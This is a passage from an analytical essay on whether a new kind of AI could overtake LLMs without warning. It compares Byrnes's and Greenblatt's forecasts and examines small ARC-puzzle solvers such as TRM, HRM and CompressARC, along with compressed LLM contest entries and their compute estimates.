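He rounds this to about 4, then widens the range to 2–4. Programs in general passed through the human range more slowly than this one curve implies, and comparing two moments within a single run can make progress look faster than it was.

Greenblatt's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, published by Redwood Research the same month, gives other figures for comparison. GPT-4 used 10 to 30 times as much effective compute (a measure that also counts better algorithms as extra compute) as GPT-3.5, and scored about 1 SD higher on exams taken by people. Greenblatt expects a gain of around 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase in effective compute once AI matches top human researchers, with "huge error bars".

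He also derives a much higher figure from the link between brain size and IQ. A person whose brain is 12% larger than average scores about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. About twenty successive 12% increases make a tenfold one, so a tenfold larger brain would add 6 SDs. Adjustments, such as allowing for the extra data that a larger AI model needs, give a range of 2–6 SDs.

A skilled player is about 2 SDs above the median, and Greenblatt places strongly superhuman play at 7.5. The 5.5 SDs between them require very different amounts of compute under these assumptions:

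| Gain per tenfold compute | Basis | Extra compute for 5.5 SDs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 SDs | Brain size and IQ, highest figure | 8 times |
| 4 SDs | AlphaGo Zero, upper figure | 24 times |
| 2 SDs | AlphaGo Zero, lower figure | 560 times |
| 1.2 SDs | Greenblatt's expectation for AI research | 38,000 times |

Greenblatt's own estimate for Go is 30 to 300 times. If a group had reached skilled-human level on ten chips, then by the top two rows it would need 80 to 240 chips for the same training time, which a start-up could rent without attracting attention. By the bottom row it would need more than 380,000 chips, which only the largest companies have.

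This calculation leaves out any improvement in the algorithm after the system reaches human level, which is where Byrnes expects rapid gains. The steepest estimate comes from brains, which also helps his case. Greenblatt gives that estimate little weight because he is forecasting AI built by current methods, but it may be the more relevant comparison for a brain-like system. The comparison is shaky, though, because ageing both shrinks brains and lowers IQ for other reasons, and some genes may affect brain size and intelligence separately. The correlation could therefore overstate what a larger brain would add.

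Go is also unusually easy to learn by practice, because a program can play millions of games against itself and the rules determine at once who won. Several commenters objected that most problems offer neither advantage, and that real experiments take time and can be expensive when they fail. Byrnes accepts that a new system would not know things it had no way of finding out, but he imagines it mastering a subject such as cryptocurrency in a day of very fast reading and coding. That is plausible for a subject whose facts are already online, but much less so for drug trials or running a company, where the system would have to wait for people, cells and markets to respond. In those fields, observers would have some time to watch the system learn even after a sudden breakthrough.

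### Whether part of a brain is useful

One commenter uses a different argument, based on evolution, to claim that there would be warning. Evolution works by small changes, and each has to be useful by itself to spread. The brain's algorithm should therefore consist of many separate innovations, say 20, and a system with only some of them should already work to some extent. It might only match an unskilled person, or be extremely expensive to run. Discovering the rest could take years, and people would be able to see the progress.

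Another commenter objects that people copying a finished design may not follow the order in which it developed. Engineers improved the steam engine step by step from cruder machines that worked, but if someone copied a modern engine part by part, it might not run until the last part was in place. Rats may also already have all the basic innovations behind human intelligence. In that case, much of the evolution from rat to human went into solving problems such as how to supply a larger brain with blood. A programmer can avoid those problems, because enlarging a model only requires changing one number and buying more chips.

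Byrnes replies that the argument doesn't affect his claim, since a brain-like system with missing parts would also fail to do anything that LLMs cannot. The two positions are compatible, because partial systems could work a little, as the first commenter expects, and still be too weak for anyone outside the field to care. The disagreement depends on how much ability the last few innovations add, and the first commenter concedes that a single one might account for most of it.

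Byrnes's argument is weakest here, because the cortex is evidence of what a finished algorithm can do but says little about the order in which researchers will discover its parts. A former modeller of the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures, suggested in the comments that the cortex does roughly what transformers do, and that LLMs lack the equivalent of the deeper structures. If so, developers would add those parts to an LLM, and the changeover would look like a series of upgrades. Byrnes also concedes that sudden leaps are rare in technologies with enormous profit potential. His counterexamples include wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin, but large companies had not spent billions trying to invent either.

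His hardware estimate may also be too low, though this matters less for warning. One commenter notes that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, which would fill 100 terabytes at one byte each, while a top gaming GPU holds 32 gigabytes. Even a trillion parameters at two bits each would need 250 gigabytes. A single GPU therefore looks too optimistic unless the algorithm is far more compact than the synapse count suggests. But ten H100s together hold 800 gigabytes, and thousands of groups could afford ten or even a hundred H100s.

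### Predicted lead times

The next table shows the time remaining until a new kind of AI first reaches superintelligence, because both men state their forecasts relative to that event. Entries marked "inferred" follow from a man's view, but he did not date them himself.

| Time before | On Byrnes's view | On Greenblatt's view |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | Toy models, papers and shared code in a niche field (inferred) | Weak versions that need far more compute than a brain, some combined with LLMs (inferred) |
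| Two years | Little-known systems that give no real help with intellectual work, perhaps with some profitable use in robotics | New or hybrid systems, trained on large clusters, that do useful work and attract investment (inferred) |
| Six months | Either the same obscurity or an impressive system that its developers are still testing (inferred) | A system on a big cluster that automates large parts of AI research (inferred) |

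Most of the second column is inferred, because Greenblatt gives only a broad range for the whole transition, from six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade. At the short end of that range, he and Byrnes overlap. They disagree most about the two-year row, where Greenblatt expects something that customers and investors would notice. Checking whether they did is a fair test of his view, but only in hindsight, since nobody knows in advance when the two years begin.

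The disagreement also determines what a forecaster should conclude if no sign appears. Suppose the prior probability of a changeover is 10%, and a clear sign has a 30% chance of appearing by a certain date even if no changeover is under way. If one is under way, that chance is 90% on Greenblatt's view of how changeovers happen, but still 30% on Byrnes's. If the date passes without a sign, a forecaster who fully accepts Greenblatt's view should cut the forecast from 10% to 1.6%, and one who fully accepts Byrnes's should leave it at 10%.

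Someone who considers the two views equally likely should lower the probability of a changeover to 6%. Seven-eighths of that 6% would be for changeovers of Byrnes's kind. The longer there are no warning signs, the less likely a changeover becomes, but the more likely it is that any changeover that does happen will come without warning.

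## Very small networks that solve ARC puzzles

If Steven Byrnes is right, the successor to LLMs may now be a toy model that few people have heard of. One place to look for it is among the very small systems that solve ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without having learned any language. One of these, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), won the top paper prize in the 2025 ARC contest. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that TRM has 7 million parameters and scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Several large LLMs released earlier that year scored lower.

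### How the Tiny Recursive Model works

The model works on three arrays of numbers:

- x is the encoded puzzle. Each cell of the input grid becomes a list of 512 numbers, and a full-sized grid has 900 cells.
- y is the current answer in the same encoded form. A small output layer can turn it back into a coloured grid at any time.
- z is a hidden state that does not correspond to any grid. It carries intermediate working from one pass to the next, as a chain of thought does in an LLM, but without words.

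A single two-layer network, f, updates both z and y:

z ← f(x + y + z), six times in a row

y ← f(y + z), once

The same network can do both jobs because it receives x only when it updates z. Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried a separate network for each job. The two networks solved 82.4% of hard Sudoku puzzles, and the single network solved 87.4% with half as many parameters.

Those seven passes make up one cycle, and three cycles make up one improvement step. During training, the first two cycles only move y and z closer to a solution. After the third, the training program compares the answer with the correct grid and adjusts the parameters, working back through all seven passes of that last cycle. The next improvement step starts with the y and z from the previous one. The parameters are adjusted up to 16 times on one puzzle, so the network learns to improve a draft answer whatever state it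 is in. Researchers call this deep supervision.

The network also estimates whether its current answer is correct. In training, work on a puzzle ends early if the network estimates that its answer is correct, which leaves more time for other puzzles. At test time the model always takes all 16 steps, which amounts to 16 × 3 × 7 = 336 passes through two layers. A network that never reused a layer would need 672 layers to reach the same depth.

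ARC has only about a thousand puzzles for training, so Jolicoeur-Martineau made up to 1,000 altered copies of each by swapping colours, rotating or reflecting the grids, and shifting their contents. At test time the model answers every copy, and the software undoes the alterations and picks the most common answer. The correct answer can win without a majority because wrong answers usually differ from one another. If 300 copies lead to the right grid and the other 700 lead to hundreds of different wrong ones, the right grid wins easily.

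### Where the model stores a puzzle's rule

When TRM answers an ARC puzzle, its input is one grid and a tag, a list of 512 numbers that identifies that copy of that puzzle. It does not receive the example pairs that a person would use to solve the puzzle. The example pairs of the test puzzles are instead part of the training data, and training adjusts the tags and the network together until each tag leads to the right transformation. This is fair because everyone who takes the test gets the examples, and the answer to the test grid stays hidden. But because the model learns a puzzle's rule by training on it, it cannot attempt a puzzle that arrives after training.

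Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested how much a trained TRM's score depends on the tags. When they replaced each puzzle's tag with a blank or random one, the score on the 400 public evaluation puzzles fell from 40% to zero, although the grids and the network were unchanged. They suggest that the network uses the tag to retrieve a stored program, which it then runs, but they did not look inside the network to confirm this.

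The claimed size of 7 million adjustable numbers also leaves out the tags. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained on 800 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 160 from a similar collection. With up to 1,000 copies of each puzzle and a 512-number tag for each copy, the tags could contain as many as 490 million adjustable numbers, 70 times as many as the network. The model uses only one tag at a time, so 7 million is a fair measure of the work done in each pass, but not of everything the system learned.

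A TRM can learn new puzzles faster if it has already trained on others. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), McGovern pretrained one on 1,280 public puzzles for 48 hours on four H100s. Fine-tuning it on a contest's puzzles then fit within the contest's compute limits, which the original method far exceeded. *How to Train Your HRM* treats some test-time training as necessary for the closely related Hierarchical Reasoning Model, because every puzzle has an entirely new rule.

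### How TRM compared with LLMs

Jolicoeur-Martineau gives these scores:

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Network that answers directly, without refinement | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Claude 3.7 | Undisclosed | 28.6% | 0.7% |
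| o3-mini (high) | Undisclosed | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Grok 4 with a custom harness | 1.7 trillion | 79.6% | 29.4% |

Even then, TRM scored far below the frontier model Grok 4 on both tests. The result was remarkable for how little computation the training took. It ran for about three days on four H100s, which at the chips' peak speed comes to about 10²¹ calculations, a twenty-thousandth of the number used to train GPT-4.

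The comparison with the weaker LLMs also slightly favors TRM. TRM was scored on public puzzles, but Jolicoeur-Martineau cites ARC Prize's leaderboard for Gemini, and that leaderboard uses semi-private ones. When ARC Prize tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private puzzles, it scored nine points lower than on the public ones. A similar drop would put TRM at about 36%, just below Gemini 2.5 Pro. And the LLMs had to work out each rule from examples in a prompt, while TRM had trained on those same examples for days.

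### The brain-inspired model and its ablations

TRM is a simplified version of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore lab Sapient published in June 2025. Sapient based HRM on the idea that the brain processes information at several levels and speeds. HRM has a slow planning module and a fast working module, which update a shared hidden state. Sapient reported that a 27-million-parameter model trained on about 1,000 puzzles scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, and posts about the paper drew more than 4 million views on X. A forecaster watching for brain-like AI could easily have taken HRM for an early example.

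ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, from August 2025, first confirmed that the performance was real. HRM scored 32% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at a total cost of $148.50, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. A system that had merely fitted itself to the public puzzles would probably have scored 10% or less on ARC-AGI-1. The organisers then removed or varied one part of the system at a time:

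| Change to HRM | Effect on the public ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| Replace the planner and worker with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Falls by about 5 points; no real difference if neither may refine its answer |
| Allow one round of refinement instead of none | Rises by 13 points |
| Train with up to 16 rounds instead of one, but use only one when answering | Rises by more than 15 points |
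| Train only on the test puzzles' own examples, without 560 other puzzles | Falls from 41% to 31% |
| Use 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost none |
| Use 30 altered copies | Falls by about 4 points |

The brain-inspired hierarchy contributed little. Even the five points may overstate its value, because HRM used more compute than the transformer that replaced it, and ARC Prize had not tried to tune the transformer. Most of the score came from repeated refinement during training and from training on the examples included with the test puzzles. Neither method was new, since the Universal Transformer already had a similar refinement loop and winning contest entries already trained on the test puzzles' examples.

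Jolicoeur-Martineau reached a similar conclusion with TRM, which drops the biological justification, the two modules and most of the parameters, and does better. She still argues that recursion matters, and the evidence on Sudoku supports her. With far fewer passes per step, TRM's score falls from 87.4% to 63.2%. Those ablations do not cover ARC puzzles. Roye-Azar and colleagues read out a TRM's answer to ARC puzzles after each recursion step, and its score rose only from 38.25% after one step to 40.5% after four. Further steps added nothing. This fits ARC Prize's finding that refinement helps mostly during training, by teaching the network to produce a better first answer.

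Two findings about voting seem to conflict. Roye-Azar and colleagues raised TRM's score from 29.25% to 40% by taking a vote among its answers to 1,000 copies of each puzzle, instead of having it answer just one. ARC Prize, however, found that HRM's score fell only slightly when the vote used fewer copies. Both findings can be true if the first few dozen votes bring most of the benefit.

### An ordinary transformer does as well

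The most useful control is a small, ordinary transformer that Mithil Vakde trained from scratch. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, posted in March 2026, reports scores of 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Those scores almost equal TRM's, without any recursion. Training the transformer and answering the puzzles took an hour and a half in total on one gaming GPU, while TRM's training used 288 GPU-hours on much better chips.

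Vakde trained the transformer, like TRM, on the test puzzles' examples and gave each puzzle its own learned tag. The score fell to 24% without the tags, and to the same level when Vakde encoded each cell's position with one coordinate instead of three. A single coordinate doesn't show that a cell has neighbours above and below it, so the network has to learn this. Vakde concludes that most of the performance came from representing the puzzles well, and expects ordinary transformers to reach 65%. As evidence, Vakde notes that several runs together solved 55% of the puzzles.

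*ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*, by N8python, reports a similar case, in which a plain transformer with 50 million parameters solved 9% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a single pass. The same network reached 47.75% with further training on the test puzzles' examples, a choice among 128 altered copies, and two attempts per puzzle. Most of the final score therefore came from these added steps.

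These controls make TRM's score weaker evidence that a tiny network with an unusual design could be an alternative to scaling. If a standard transformer does equally well under similar conditions, the new design explains little of the result. LLMs are also transformers, so a small transformer's success is hardly a sign that a different kind of AI is overtaking them.

Vakde's explanation for the success of HRM and TRM is that people drew conclusions about recursion from too few ablations. That criticism partly applies to the transformer result too. Vakde's model and TRM differ in many ways, so their equal scores show only that recursion is unnecessary for reaching about 44%, not that it is worthless.

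### Learning from one puzzle at a time

All of these networks learn hundreds of puzzles together, so a skill learned from one can help with another. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, instead trains a new, randomly initialized network of 76,000 parameters on each puzzle alone. According to ARC Prize (2025), it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming GPU. On ARC-AGI-2 it solves about 4%.

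The method rests on the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best explanation of some data is the one that lets a person write the data down most briefly. The total length has two parts:

total length = bits to describe the rule + bits to correct the rule's mistakes

Listing every cell of every grid needs no rule but many corrections. A rule such as "copy the grid and fill each closed shape with red" takes few bits to state and, if it is right, needs no corrections. A short but wrong rule also takes few bits to state, but correcting its errors takes many more. CompressARC trains its network to minimize an estimate of the total bits needed for the rule and its corrections, and the network then fills in the missing grid according to the pattern it has found. Instead of searching through possible rules, CompressARC uses ordinary gradient descent, the gradual adjustment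 of parameters that trains nearly all neural networks.

CompressARC's 20% is close to what the bigger networks score when they too learn only from the puzzle they are solving. Vakde's transformer fell from 44% to 20% in that test. ARC Prize did not run it on HRM but guessed that HRM would score about 21%. Roughly half of the bigger networks' score on ARC-AGI-1 seems to come from a puzzle's own examples, and the other half from training on many related puzzles. That training is a small version of what pretraining does for an LLM.

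### A solver without a neural network

AlexNot, the symbolic system by Case and Danger, also looks for the shortest description, but it writes the description as a program that a person can read. It imitates evolution by varying candidate programs and keeping those that compress the examples best. Hand-written pattern-matchers for basic ideas, such as movement and sameness, guide the search. AlexNot keeps many candidate explanations, so it can roughly estimate how likely each answer is.

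It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, equivalent to 16 of 120, compared with about nine for TRM. It needs no training, and each puzzle takes 30 seconds of processor time, which costs $0.000035. It can go through all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes on the contest's hardware.

That left most of the contest's time free, so Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that had won in 2025 with 24.03% on the private puzzles. The combined system scored 31.53% on the 2026 public leaderboard. The two scores come from different hidden sets, so the 7.5-point gap is only a rough measure of what AlexNot added. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI and see the combination as more promising.

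AlexNot's price doesn't include the knowledge its makers built into it. Other systems here get similar help. Vakde and Jolicoeur-Martineau train on recoloured and rotated copies of puzzles, so their networks don't have to discover that a rule usually still holds after such changes. AlexNot's pattern-matchers build in more of this knowledge, and Claude helped with the code, so the system is not wholly independent of LLMs. Its running cost is still low, but some of the efficiency comes from designing the system for one kind of puzzle, and the designers would have to do that work again for another.

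### The 76-million-parameter model

The highest score by a small network came in the contest that ended in December 2026. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. That score is more than four times TRM's on puzzles of similar difficulty. It is also better evidence than a score on public puzzles, because the leaderboard uses the semi-private ones.

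Faisal's account does not describe the model's design, its training data or how many attempts its makers made, and each could change what the score means. A network "trained from scratch" starts from random parameters, but its training data may still include puzzles written by an LLM. Artificial puzzles were central to NVARC's 2025 entry, and if the 76-million-parameter model learned from large numbers of LLM-written ones, its total training compute should include some of the LLM's. Thousands of teams submitted nearly 100,000 entries across the two 2026 contests, so some unusual system was likely to score well in any case.

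In December 2025, 35.69% would have been close to the score of the leading commercial LLM, Claude Opus 4.5, which ARC Prize put at 37.6% for $2.20 a puzzle. By December 2026, that score was far below the 87.22% that Frieder's compressed LLM reached on the same leaderboard.

| System | Type | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000-parameter network, new for each puzzle | 20% | About 4% | 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming GPU |
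| HRM | 27-million-parameter refining network | 41% (32% semi-private) | 5% (2% semi-private) | 9 hours for 100 semi-private puzzles |
| TRM | 7-million-parameter refining network | 44.6% | 7.8% | 3 days on four H100s |
| Vakde's model | Ordinary small transformer | 44% | 7% | 1.5 hours on a gaming GPU |
| AlexNot | Program search, no network | No score reported | 13.33% | 30 processor-seconds per puzzle |
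| 2026 contest entry | 76-million-parameter model | No score reported | 35.69% (semi-private) | Not reported |

*Scores are for public puzzles unless marked otherwise.*

### What the results say about efficiency

These systems are strong evidence that ARC-AGI-1 and 2 need far less compute than LLMs use on them. Vakde's 67 cents covers all the training the network ever had, and averages less than a fifth of a cent for each of the 400 puzzles. That average would not hold for a single new puzzle, because Vakde trains on all of the puzzles at once and adding one would require more training. An LLM can start on a new puzzle immediately.

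LLMs are also getting cheaper. The newsletter article *reasoning for a tenth of a cent*, based on material from the AI company Pathway, reports that BDH-CQ, a 150-million-parameter model, scores 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.0007 a puzzle. A small OpenAI model on its lowest setting scored 34.2% at 11 times the cost, which is still less than one cent a puzzle.

Chollet and colleagues judged in January 2026 that high accuracy on these puzzles had become mostly an engineering problem, but that reaching it efficiently still required new scientific ideas. The following months proved them right about accuracy. The small systems have produced ideas for efficiency, but so far these have been shown to work only at low scores. The remaining puzzles may require the broad knowledge that the small systems leave out.

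The trend since 2025 does not suggest that small networks are catching up either. Between TRM's paper and the end of the 2026 contest, the best score by a small network without an LLM rose from about 8% to about 36%. Over roughly the same period, the winning contest score, under limits on hardware and time, rose from 24% to 91%. The small networks improved by a larger factor, but the gap between them and the winner grew from about 16 points to 55. Larger systems also adopted ideas from the small ones. For example, NVARC's winning 2025 ensemble included parts of TRM. This is what one would expect if small networks were becoming components of LLM-based systems.

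The earlier worked example gave a likelihood ratio of 4 to a small system that matched the frontier and contained no LLM. That has not happened. Cheap systems have done surprisingly well on puzzles that better-resourced systems do far better on, which would be fairly likely whether or not a changeover was under way. If the probability of this result were 0.5 during a changeover and 0.4 otherwise, the ratio would be 1.25 and a forecast of 10% would rise to 12%.

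The LessWrong commenter galen agrees that HRM's ARC score came mostly from altered copies and ordinary training, but expects a large jump in capabilities once somebody works out how to scale and pretrain such networks. Galen argues that they must have different strengths from transformers because they solve mazes and Sudokus on which transformers fail completely. This is a reasonable ground for further research, but the forecast depends on a way to scale and pretrain these networks that nobody has found yet.

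### Whether any of this transfers

TRM also works on puzzles other than ARC's. It solves 87.4% of very hard Sudokus after training on 1,000 of them, and 85.3% of large mazes, while DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini scored zero on both. But these are also grid puzzles, and Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a separate network for each. The design that did best on Sudoku scored zero on the mazes, so the mazes needed a different design. TRM also gives one fixed answer to each input, which rules out most uses of an LLM, where a question may have many good answers.

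AlexNot has had the clearest success outside grids. Case and Danger built a version called AlexNot-ODE that uses a few noisy measurements to rediscover differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time. The examples come from physics, the life sciences and business. This shows that searching for short descriptions is useful beyond ARC, but the task suits the method unusually well because an equation is already a short program. For the games of ARC-AGI-3, Case and Danger offer only design sketches, and Frieder's agent ran an LLM.

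A modest but informative next step would be a small network that solves new puzzles when given their examples as input, without training on them. HRM's developers told ARC Prize that this had worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but that identity tags worked better on ARC, where examples are scarce. ARC Prize did not test the claim. Success would remove the main difference between how these networks and people solve a new puzzle.

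It would still leave the network confined to grids. The sign would be strong only if the learning method worked on a task that matters to LLM developers and that its inventors had not designed it for. Predicting text is the obvious choice, because the loss allows an exact comparison. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) shows how to set up such a test, with a network that refines its hidden state several times before predicting each token, without writing any extra text. Suppose a model of this kind matched an ordinary transformer's loss with a tenth of the training compute, and kept that advantage when its developers made it ten times and then a hundred times larger. Suppose also that an ablation showed the recursion was responsible. That result would be hard to explain unless the method was better, and it could justify the large update, from 10% to about 50%, that the strict threshold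 described earlier allows.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether these networks improve when made larger. TRM got worse on Sudoku when Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled its layers, and also when she added capacity in another way. She attributes this to a shortage of training data. If she is right, the same design might benefit from more layers on a task with plenty of data. The ordinary transformers did improve with size. Vakde lists going from four layers to eight among the biggest sources of improvement, and N8python's single-pass score rose from 4.4% at 7 million parameters to 8.5% at 50 million, on the same amount of training data. So even on puzzles chosen to resist scaling, a larger ordinary transformer has so far been the safer choice.

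A new kind of AI could also begin to overtake LLMs without affecting these scores. A system that learned as people do, through months of varied experience, might be poor at coloured-grid puzzles until late in its development, and its makers might have no reason to enter a puzzle contest. ARC-AGI-2 will also be less useful after 2026, because that year's contest was the last official one to use it and the best entries already score above 90%. If a small system reached the same level in 2027, its score would not distinguish it from LLMs, however good its learning algorithm was, and forecasters would have to look at its costs or at a harder test.

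## Compressed language models that win small-compute contests

On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize released the results of its last official contest on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that four teams scored above 85%, the target in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, on the private puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25%. The winning score in 2025 was 24.03%.

Every entry ran without internet access for at most twelve hours on the same small computer, which had four NVIDIA L4 data-centre chips with 24 GB of memory each. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, explain that one run has to cover all 240 hidden puzzles. That allows three minutes per puzzle, close to the 2.7 minutes a person typically takes. Chollet and colleagues put the cost of the 2025 winner at $0.20 per puzzle, and a 2026 entry that used its full twelve hours would have cost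 about the same.

The improvement was also fast. In March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* concluded that puzzles combining more than two or three steps overwhelmed the methods of the time. Nine months later, a cheap machine solved nine-tenths of the test. It was running a compressed language model, but a forecaster watching for small systems that match the frontier could easily mistake the result for a sign of a new kind of AI until they checked.

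### What the entries contained

Neither Faisal's report nor EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) names the model in Chen's entry. Faisal attributes the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which could describe either a rival to LLMs or an LLM that writes and tests programs.

Chen very probably used a pretrained language model. The 2025 winner was a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA, whose researchers entered it, and Nguyen and Trinh identify its base as an LLM from Alibaba's Qwen family. In the parallel ARC-AGI-3 contest, ARC Prize gave its first mid-year prizes to three teams that all ran downloadable LLMs of about 30 billion parameters. One was Tufa Labs, which later finished second to Chen on ARC-AGI-2. The best model trained from scratch scored 35.69%, far below the winners. The contest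 rules in *ARC-AGI-3* require prize winners to publish their solutions, so anyone can check whether Chen's code loads a pretrained model.

Nguyen and Trinh also entered, and their 189 test runs show how well different LLMs could do on the contest computer. The next table adds Frieder's entry, which used the same LLM as their best entry. All scores are for the semi-private puzzles.

| LLM | How the entrants used it | ARC-AGI-2 |
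|---|---|---|
| NVARC's 4-billion-parameter model | As released | 29.0% |
| The same | More training on real puzzles, better scheduling | 33.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | First attempt | 26.8% |
| The same | Training on its own correct solutions, better use of the time limit | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Pruned, with a tool that checks programs | 56.7% |
| The same | Frieder's team of agents | 87.2% |

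Better LLMs and better ways of using them both helped. The last two rows are 30 points apart, and most of the rise from 26.8% to 44.0% came from how the model was used during the run. Tufa Labs, by contrast, told ARC Prize that its gains on ARC-AGI-3 came from better base models and from giving the model images, and that hand-made tools made the results worse.

More puzzle training did little to improve NVARC's model. Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 artificial puzzles from 12,000 rules, but none of the versions they trained on artificial puzzles beat the version trained on 1,920 real ones. NVARC's makers had already trained the model on millions of puzzle examples, so it may have had little left to learn from that kind of data. The larger models came with broad pretraining on text and code that the contest entrants could not have paid for themselves.

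### How Frieder's system works

Frieder's system runs Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which the Qwen team released in August 2026. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a mixture of experts. Each layer contains 512 small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The main network has 125 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion of them for each token. Lookup tables for short sequences of tokens hold another 51 billion, for a total of 176 billion.

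The model therefore does little arithmetic for each token, but it takes up a lot of memory. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* gives its size as 355 GB at full precision, while the four L4s have 96 GB in total. Frieder combined three techniques to fit the model into that memory and leave room for several agents to work at once.

Pruning deletes the experts that contribute least. Nguyen and Trinh reduced the same model from 512 to 296 experts per layer. They first scored each expert by the size of its output, multiplied by the router's weight for it and averaged over the tokens it received. Accuracy fell when they chose experts only by how often the router used them. Pruning and two changes to how the software stored its working memory let the chips hold 1.96 million tokens of ongoing work, up from 0.55 million.

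Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. Frieder used three bits for the experts' parameters instead of the usual 16, so each stored number can take only eight values. Unsloth's three-bit version of the full model needs 90 GB. Using too few bits can make a model much worse. *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* (Migdał, 2026) found that a four-bit version of a smaller Qwen model matched the original on a coding test, but a one-bit version did about as well as random guessing on difficult science questions.

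Distillation repairs some of the damage. In general, it trains one model, the student, to reproduce the probabilities that another model, the teacher, gives to each possible next token. The student's error at one position is usually

error = Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum covers every token. The error is zero when the two agree. Suppose the teacher gives "red" 70%, "blue" 25% and everything else 5%. Ordinary text would tell the student only that the next word was "red", but the teacher also tells it that "blue" was plausible and "Tuesday" was not. In Frieder's version, which is quantization-aware, the student trains with the rounding already in place and learns to compensate for it.

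On ARC-AGI-2, several agents work on a puzzle independently. Each writes a program meant to turn the left-hand grids into the right-hand ones, and tests it on the example pairs, which it can do without knowing the hidden answer. Another agent, the refiner, then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answers. Nguyen and Trinh found that a program that fit the examples usually gave the right answer to the test grid too, though a wrong rule can sometimes fit all the examples.

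Other parts of the system save time. A small drafting model predicts the next few tokens, and the LLM checks several predictions at once, which is faster than generating the tokens one by one. The software also keeps each agent's session in memory while its program runs, so the LLM doesn't have to process the whole session again. Frieder recorded the agents' work and used it for reinforcement learning. One of the submissions chosen for each contest used the resulting parameters.

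The highest ARC-AGI-2 score was 87.22%. A similar system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using one larger chip for nine hours. Its agents saved confirmed rules, rejected rules and useful bits of code in files, and the model's parameters did not change in response to the games. Both scores are the best of several submissions, so they may slightly overstate how well the systems perform. When Nguyen and Trinh repeated identical runs of NVARC's model, the scores had a standard deviation of about two points.

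Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result, which also makes a new learning algorithm an unlikely explanation. Almost every part of the system is a way to get better performance from an existing LLM on a small machine.

### What the contest's limits leave out

A standard rule of thumb gives a rough figure for the pretraining that the contest's limits leave out:

pretraining compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

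For each active parameter, the network does about two calculations (a multiplication and an addition) when it processes a token. Training adds about four more calculations to work out how to adjust the parameter, while running the finished model takes only the first two.

Qiu and colleagues give the number of active parameters as 6 billion, but for training tokens they say only that the model used about a third as many as its predecessor. A figure of 12 trillion is therefore an assumption. It gives

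6 × (6 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 4 × 10²³ calculations

The number of tokens is probably above 4 trillion, because the Qwen team used that many just to test a much smaller model. If 20 trillion is a reasonable upper limit, the range is 1.4 × 10²³ to 7 × 10²³. The range leaves out the Qwen team's later training stages and Frieder's distillation and reinforcement learning.

The chips set a maximum for the final run. An L4 can do about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second at 8-bit precision. Twelve hours is 43,200 seconds, so four of them can do at most

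4 × (2.4 × 10¹⁴) × 43,200 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ calculations

Pretraining therefore took at least 10,000 times as much compute as the contest run. Even with only 4 trillion training tokens, the factor would be more than 3,000. The real factor is probably much larger, because chips that generate text spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. Nguyen and Trinh's 27-billion-parameter model produced about 21 million tokens in twelve hours. At two calculations per parameter per token, that is about 10¹⁸ calculations, or less than 3% of the maximum for that time. The contest computer would need about 14 years at full speed for the pretraining, if the model and its training data fitted in memory.

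The next table compares this with two small networks that started from random parameters.

| System | Training compute | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vakde's transformer | About 10¹⁸, including answering the puzzles | 7% (public) |
| Tiny Recursive Model | About 10²¹ | 7.8% (public) |
| Frieder's entry | About 4 × 10²³, plus later stages | 87.22% (semi-private) |

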